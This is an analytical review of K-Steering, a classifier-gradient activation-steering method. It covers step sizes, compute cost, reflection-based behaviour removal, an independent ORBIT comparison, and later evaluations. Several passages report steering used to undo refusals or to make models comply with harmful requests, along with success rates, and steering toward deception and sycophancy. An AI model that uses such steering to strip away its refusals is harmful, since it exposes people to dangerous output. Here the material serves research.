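Oozeer and colleagues tried 1 to 10 steering steps with α from 0.2 to 4.6, and plotted detailed results for steering toward empirical grounding and away from the straw man. With α at or below 1, the score rose gradually as they added steps. With α between 1 and 3, it peaked sharply within a few steps. With α above 3, the text soon lost coherence and the score fell to zero. The best results came from two steps with an α of 2.6 or 3.0.

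On the six pairs in the table, taking several steps did better than a single step once, equally well twice and worse three times. The paper describes this as comparable performance from a narrower range of α, which is fair. But the narrower range doesn't make the search smaller, because the number of steps must now be chosen too. Twelve values of α and ten step counts make 120 combinations for each pair of styles.

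Multiplying each best α by its number of steps gives a rough measure of the total distance the repeated steps cover, assuming no decay. These products range from 3.6 to 8.0, with a mean of 5.5. The best α values for a single step range from 3.4 to 10.2, with a mean of 6.2. The two optimal settings in the detailed plot, at 5.2 and 6.0, fall in the same range. So the small steps may have worked mainly by adding up to one step of the usual size, and following a curve may have contributed little. The comparison isn't exact, because the paper describes the repeated steps as an experiment on layer 14 and doesn't make clear whether the other layers were steered too.

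Marks proposed repeating the gradient step to reach a target that a single step misses, but this use remains untested. It requires at least two targets, and these experiments have one. Ghasemi and colleagues later tested several targets, but with a single gradient step.

### What it costs

Each step requires a forward pass through the classifier to compute the logits and a backward pass of about the same cost to compute the gradient. For S steps on a text of T tokens, with activations of length d, hidden layers of width w and n labels, the cost of steering one layer grows in proportion to

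S · T · (d·w + w² + w·n)

CAA adds one vector at each token, so the compute it needs is proportional to T · d. Ghasemi and colleagues arrive at the same per-token formula for K-Steering.

For Llama-3.2-3B, d is 3,072. With w = 256 and ten labels, the two passes take about 1.7 million multiplications per token, compared with about 3,000 operations for CAA. Oozeer and colleagues describe the difference as several orders of magnitude. But the language model itself takes around 3 billion multiplications per token, so one K-Steering step at one layer adds only about 0.05%, and ten steps at all 28 layers would add about 15%. The delay could be greater than these percentages suggest, because each step has to wait for the previous one.

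Finding good settings takes more compute. Each combination of α and step count needs its own set of generated and judged answers, and the paper's code handled prompts one at a time. Oozeer et al. give this as the reason they tested repeated steps on so few pairs.

### Removing a behavior by reflection

An operator who only wants to suppress a behavior can list it as one to avoid and take an ordinary gradient step. The paper also offers a procedure that has no α to tune. It computes the gradient v of the unwanted logit, or of the mean if there are several, and reflects the activation across the plane through the origin perpendicular to v:

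a′ = a − 2((a·v)/(v·v))v

Here a·v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Without the factor of 2, the formula would be directional ablation, which Arditi and colleagues (2024) used to stop models from refusing requests. Ablation deletes the part of the activation that lies along v, while reflection reverses it. For a = (3, 1) and v = (1, 1), the dot product is 4 and v·v is 2, so ablation gives (1, −1) and reflection gives (−1, −3). Reflection keeps the activation's length at √10, whereas ablation shortens it to √2.

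Reflection helps only if a·v is positive. To first order, it changes the unwanted logit by −2(a·v), so when a·v is negative, the logit rises and the procedure strengthens the behavior it is supposed to remove. For example, with a = (−3, 1) and the same v, the dot product is −2, the reflected activation is (−1, 3), and the logit rises by about 4. Plain ablation has the same flaw, but the change is half as large. An ordinary gradient step avoids the flaw because it always moves against v. Skipping the reflection whenever a·v is negative would fix the problem, but the published algorithm doesn't include this check.

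Even when the sign is right, the move can be too large. In the toy network at (2, 1), the logits are 4 for casual and 3 for concise, and the gradient for concise is (3, 3). Reflection sends the activation to (−1, −2), where both logits are zero, so it removes casual along with concise. Plain ablation sends it to (0.5, −0.5), where concise is zero and casual is 1. Moving only as far as needed to bring concise to zero, to (1.5, 0.5), would leave casual at 3.

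Oozeer and colleagues compared reflection with plain ablation along the difference-in-means vector, which they label CAA, at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. They scored the results with the same judge-based formula. Reflection did better on six of ten debate styles, including burden of proof (0.68 against 0.41) and reductio (0.63 against 0.43). It did worse on concession, moral framing, precedent and straw man. Over the ten styles, reflection averaged 0.53 and ablation 0.49.

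On the six tones, reflection never came out ahead. It tied on empathetic at 0.79 and lost by 0.04 or less on four others, but on expert it scored 0.43, against 0.70 for CAA and 0.56 for DCT. The two main methods differ both in where the direction comes from and in whether they delete or reverse it, so either difference could explain the wins on debate styles. Reflecting activations along the CAA vector would separate the effects of these differences, and it would need no classifier.

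## An independent test and the paper's reception

The results described so far all come from K-Steering's developers. In June 2026, Ghasemi and colleagues at the University of Southern California ran K-Steering as a baseline for their own method, ORBIT. They used ToneBank and a new dataset, TraitFactory, whose 1,077 questions invite answers that reveal personality. In their main tests, they steered models toward five tones and five traits: deception, evil, humor, empathy and sycophancy. One of their three models, Llama-3.2-3B, also appears in the K-Steering paper, so the ToneBank tests on that model come closest to a replication.

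### How ORBIT works

ORBIT rotates activations instead of adding to them. For each behavior, it starts from the CAA vector and the main direction of the variation that this vector leaves out. The directions for all the target behaviors span one small subspace. At each token, ORBIT finds the behaviors that the activation points away from and combines their CAA directions into a single target, with the most weight on the behavior furthest off. It then rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace onto that target, keeping its length and leaving the rest unchanged. Using a single rotation avoids the problem that separate rotations for each behavior could undo one another. An optional extra push helps when little of the activation lies in the subspace.

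GPT-4o-mini rates the resulting text from 0 to 10 for each target behavior and from 0 to 100 for coherence. To catch cases where one behavior rises at another's expense, Ghasemi and colleagues also report a "geometric gain". If Δ₁ to Δ_K are the changes in the target scores relative to unsteered text, then, apart from a small constant,

gain = ± (|Δ₁| · |Δ₂| · … · |Δ_K|)^(1/K)

with a plus sign only if every target improved. Raising two tones by 4 and 1 points gives a gain of 2. Raising one by 4 and lowering the other by 1 gives −2. This is an improvement on the mean probability in the K-Steering paper, which cannot distinguish a blend from one strong tone. It has an odd side, though. Lowering both tones by 1 gives −1, which counts as better than raising one by 4 and lowering the other by 1. A method that changes almost nothing scores about zero.

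### K-Steering falls behind CAA

The table gives the judge's average scores on ToneBank, each followed by coherence.

| Model | K | Unsteered | K-Steering | CAA | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 3.80 / 90.4 | 4.59 / 83.6 | 5.75 / 87.7 | 6.11 / 87.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 5.06 / 90.8 | 4.91 / 83.8 | 5.72 / 86.2 | 5.94 / 88.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 5.22 / 90.9 | 4.96 / 83.9 | 5.49 / 86.1 | 5.79 / 88.0 |
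| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1 | 4.10 / 91.2 | 4.10 / 90.9 | 6.88 / 86.5 | 7.03 / 88.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2 | 5.07 / 90.9 | 5.05 / 91.0 | 6.00 / 85.8 | 6.44 / 86.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3 | 5.21 / 90.8 | 5.24 / 91.2 | 5.62 / 84.5 | 5.59 / 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 3.86 / 89.6 | 4.16 / 84.3 | 5.80 / 87.1 | 6.14 / 87.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 4.98 / 90.4 | 4.90 / 86.1 | 5.67 / 85.7 | 6.09 / 88.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 5.16 / 90.2 | 4.88 / 88.4 | 5.74 / 86.8 | 5.65 / 87.8 |

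On Llama-3.2-3B, CAA raised the score by 1.95 points with one target, 0.66 with two and 0.27 with three. K-Steering raised it by 0.79 with one target, but with two or three its text scored slightly below the unsteered text. This ranking is the reverse of the one Oozeer and colleagues got from their evaluation classifier on the same model and dataset. The results conflict less with those from their LLM judge, which put K-Steering well ahead of CAA for one tone, almost level for two and behind for three.

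Across both datasets and all three models, CAA outscored K-Steering in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied in the other. On TraitFactory with three traits, K-Steering never changed the average score by more than 0.03. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training absorbs the gradient signal. They did not test this, and it would not explain the poor results on ToneBank, where the tones are harmless.

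Scores can be compared within a row of the table but not between rows. Each tone appears equally often at every K, so the unsteered average should stay the same, yet on Llama-3.2-3B it rises from 3.80 to 5.22. The judge probably gives a tone a higher score when it rates other tones at the same time.

The table also has no margins of error. In two of the paper's smaller experiments, every printed average is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests 16 answers per combination. If the main test used a similar number of answers, K-Steering's deficit of 0.15 against unsteered text could be noise, but its deficit of 1.16 against CAA for single tones is harder to dismiss as noise.

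The geometric gains are less reliable than the scores. With one target, the gain should equal the change in score. For K-Steering on Llama-3.2-3B, that change is 0.79, but the paper reports a gain of 1.24. The gains for CAA and ORBIT are also too high, so the two sets of figures may come from different samples. CAA also does better than K-Steering on the share of targeted tones that improved. With three targets on that model, 35% improved under CAA and 15% under K-Steering. Only 48% improved under ORBIT, so the positive average gain that the paper emphasizes does not mean that all three tones usually improved.

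### Whether the test was fair to K-Steering

Ghasemi and colleagues reimplemented K-Steering with different settings from the original.

| Setting | Oozeer and colleagues | Ghasemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units per hidden layer | 256 | 128 |
| Passes through the training data | 30 | 5 |
| Training loss | Softmax cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
| Training activation | Last token of the response | Last token of the prompt |
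| Range searched for α | Typically 0.1 to 1,024 | 1 to 32 |
| Rounds of search | 12 | 8 |

The change of loss may not have hurt, since binary cross-entropy arguably suits K-Steering better than softmax training does. K-Steering raises the target logits regardless of the others. Binary cross-entropy treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, so a high logit means the tone is present whatever the other logits are, whereas softmax training determines only the differences between logits.

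The short training is more of a concern. Ghasemi and colleagues used at most 150 contrasting pairs per tone, or up to 1,500 responses for five tones. Five passes in batches of 32 would give the classifier only about 235 updates. The training activations also come from the end of the prompt, before the model starts its answer, so the classifier learns to recognize an instruction to be casual without ever seeing casual text. The original has a milder form of this problem. But Ghasemi and colleagues list the same token position for every method, and CAA worked well with it.

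The range of α matters most for Qwen. In the pilot, Luke Marks could raise α to 500 on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with a limit of about 50 on Llama-3.2-3B. These values do not carry over directly because of the batch-size effect, but both are well above a ceiling of 32. On Qwen-2.5-7B, K-Steering barely changed the scores or the coherence. A search for the largest α that keeps text coherent should normally reduce coherence somewhat, as it did for CAA. The search most likely reached its ceiling while the steering was still too weak, so the Qwen results provide little evidence about K-Steering.

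The result on Llama-3.2-3B points to a poor steering direction or a poor choice of layer, rather than weak steering. The short training could have caused either. With one target, K-Steering was strong enough to reduce coherence from 90.4 to 83.6, a larger drop than CAA caused, but it gained less than half as much as CAA. In one published example, K-Steering steers an answer about sustainable living toward caution. The judge gave both the steered and unsteered text 3 out of 10 for caution, but coherence fell from 95 to 85, and the steered answer recommends replacing "incandespendent" light bulbs.

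Ghasemi and colleagues also varied α for one pair of traits, humorous and sycophantic, on Llama-3.1-8B. Even raising α to four times its calibrated value had little effect on K-Steering, whose score stayed below 1.8 at every layer they tried. Without the calibrated value, it is hard to know how far this extends the range, since four times that value would be 4 if it were 1 and 128 if it were 32.

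The listed settings also don't fully describe the experiments. With two traits on Qwen, CAA's coherence fell to 28.5 at an α of 1, but in the main results it was 83.9, supposedly with an α of at least 1. Either the two tests steered different layers or the search for α went below its stated minimum.

Ghasemi and colleagues were testing a rival method and had little reason to tune it as carefully as their own. Oozeer and colleagues likewise had little reason to tune CAA as carefully as K-Steering. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the wider problem that most steering methods do well on datasets made for them and often aren't tested on earlier ones. ORBIT's lead on ToneBank is more persuasive in this respect, because the dataset came from a competitor.

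Nonlinear methods may be especially easy to underrate this way. In *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues used Curveball, the nonlinear method of Raval and colleagues, as a baseline for getting models to comply with harmful requests. It succeeded on at most 2% of them, while adding a fixed vector succeeded on 76% to 94%. Abdullaev and colleagues warned that they had fitted Curveball to 256 examples, while its developers had used 1,500 to 2,000. A fixed vector is an average, so a small training set hurts it much less. Still, a method that fails without careful training is less useful, and K-Steering's developers have not shown how much data their method needs.

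### Adding a new behavior

Ghasemi and colleagues also object that K-Steering limits the operator to a fixed set of behaviors. Adding another requires new labeled data and a new classifier, because the old classifier has no logit for it. Oozeer and colleagues' claim of "dynamic composition of behaviors without retraining" is also correct, but it applies only to behaviors the classifier was trained on. For example, a classifier trained on six tones can steer toward any of the 41 combinations of up to three of them.

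Retraining the classifier to add a behavior takes little extra work, because the classifier is small and most of the work is generating the example responses, which CAA and ORBIT also need. A less obvious problem is that retraining also changes the gradients for the old labels, so the operator would have to recalibrate α for combinations that already worked. ORBIT avoids this because it derives each vector from a tone and its opposite, such as expert and novice, regardless of which other tones are in the set.

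### The missing comparison with prompting

Neither paper compares steering with the simplest alternative, which is to ask the model for a casual and concise answer. This is surprising because both groups used prompting to make their training data, and the classifier would have had little to learn from if the model had not followed the instructions.

Large evaluations often find prompting stronger than steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using up to 500 concepts. It measured how clearly the text expressed a concept and how much each method damaged fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. The comparison did not include K-Steering, but it included one-step and multi-step versions of ODESteer, which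 also follows the gradient of a learned nonlinear function.

Jin, Deng and colleagues report an exception in *Beyond Steering Vector*, where their method, FLAS, consistently beats prompting on AxBench, an earlier benchmark. Yang and colleagues also tested FLAS and judged it less favorably, probably because they counted a wider range of side effects.

These comparisons concern one concept at a time, and steering might do relatively better on combinations. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) tested two and three behaviors together on Qwen3-8B. It trained special input tokens for the behaviors, plus one that stands for "and". These tokens worked better than written instructions on combinations absent from training, and using both together worked best. CAA failed to combine behaviors at all. The tokens' success shows that instructions leave room for improvement,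 but because the tokens are part of the model's input, it doesn't show that changing activations would work as well.

### Later tests of K-Steering

One later paper, *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), compares K-Steering directly with prompting and finds that K-Steering scores higher. Mistral-7B had to answer in a given language, reason step by step and comply with harmful requests. The score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of success and relevance, so it is zero if either is zero. Averaged over nine languages, K-Steering scored 51.7, prompting 46.0, ORBIT 37.7 and CAA 18.8. The paper's own two methods scored 78.0 and 91.7.

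K-Steering's overall average combines zeros in German, Spanish and Polish with scores between 65.6 and 82.8 in the other six languages, where it averaged 77.6. In those six, it did far better than prompting, which never scored above 55.2. The three zeros look more like calibration or training failures than a general weakness of the method.

The task probably also put prompting at a disadvantage, since models are trained to refuse harmful requests however the prompt is worded. When the same paper replaced harmful compliance with truthfulness, prompting averaged 69.3. The result still matters for the dispute over ORBIT, because K-Steering beat both ORBIT and CAA on a combination of three behaviors and so does not always come last, as it did on ToneBank.

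*Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) tested K-Steering on a small network that moves through a grid and can reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. K-Steering raised the probability of the upper route only from 0.43 to 0.45, the same as steering in a random direction, while the paper's own method raised it to 0.82. The paper explains that methods that compare activations struggle here because the network's activation at the fork is identical whichever way it is about to go, so a classifier has nothing to learn from. A language model's activations carry the prompt and the text so far, so this failure is weak evidence about how well K-Steering can steer tone.

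Other papers only cite the method. Abdullaev and colleagues mention it as an example of steering that depends on the input, and Raval and colleagues list it as related work.

### Publication, software and reuse

The paper appeared as a preprint in May 2025 and was revised in September 2025 and April 2026. In November 2025 it was published in the Findings of EMNLP, a major conference on natural language processing. Findings is a companion volume for papers that pass peer review but do not get a place in the main conference. The published record lists Narmeen Oozeer, Luke Marks, Fazl Barez and Amirali Abdullah as authors, and the April 2026 version adds Shreyans Jain. Oozeer, Marks and Jain give their affiliation as Martian, an AI company. Barez is at the University of Oxford and Whitebox, and Abdullah is at Martian and Thoughtworks, a software consultancy. According to the LessWrong post,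 Oozeer developed the method, Marks produced the baselines and Abdullah supervised. The latest revision came two months before ORBIT, so it does not reply to ORBIT.

Martian has turned the research code into a public toolkit. The front page of its documentation, *K-Steering*, lists tools for searching over steering strengths and for loading the user's own datasets, which make it routine to train on new behaviors. The software still feels like a research release. Martian recommends running it from a copy of the code repository, and the introductory example trains a classifier on ten samples to show how the commands work.

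Thoughtworks published the article by Abdullah and Mahajani under the subtitle "Why K-Steering is reshaping LLM activation engineering". The article is promotional, and the papers that have tested or cited K-Steering do not support the subtitle's claim. It reports success rates of 70–80% for controlling tone and debate style, but refers readers to the paper for how success was measured. Abdullah and Mahajani are more cautious in their practical advice, calling the work early and recommending that readers try it in production for one behavior at a time, although the method's main purpose is to combine several.

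Ghasemi and colleagues adopted the paper's ToneBank dataset, generated TraitFactory's questions in a similar way, and borrowed the practice of raising α until a judge finds the text incoherent.
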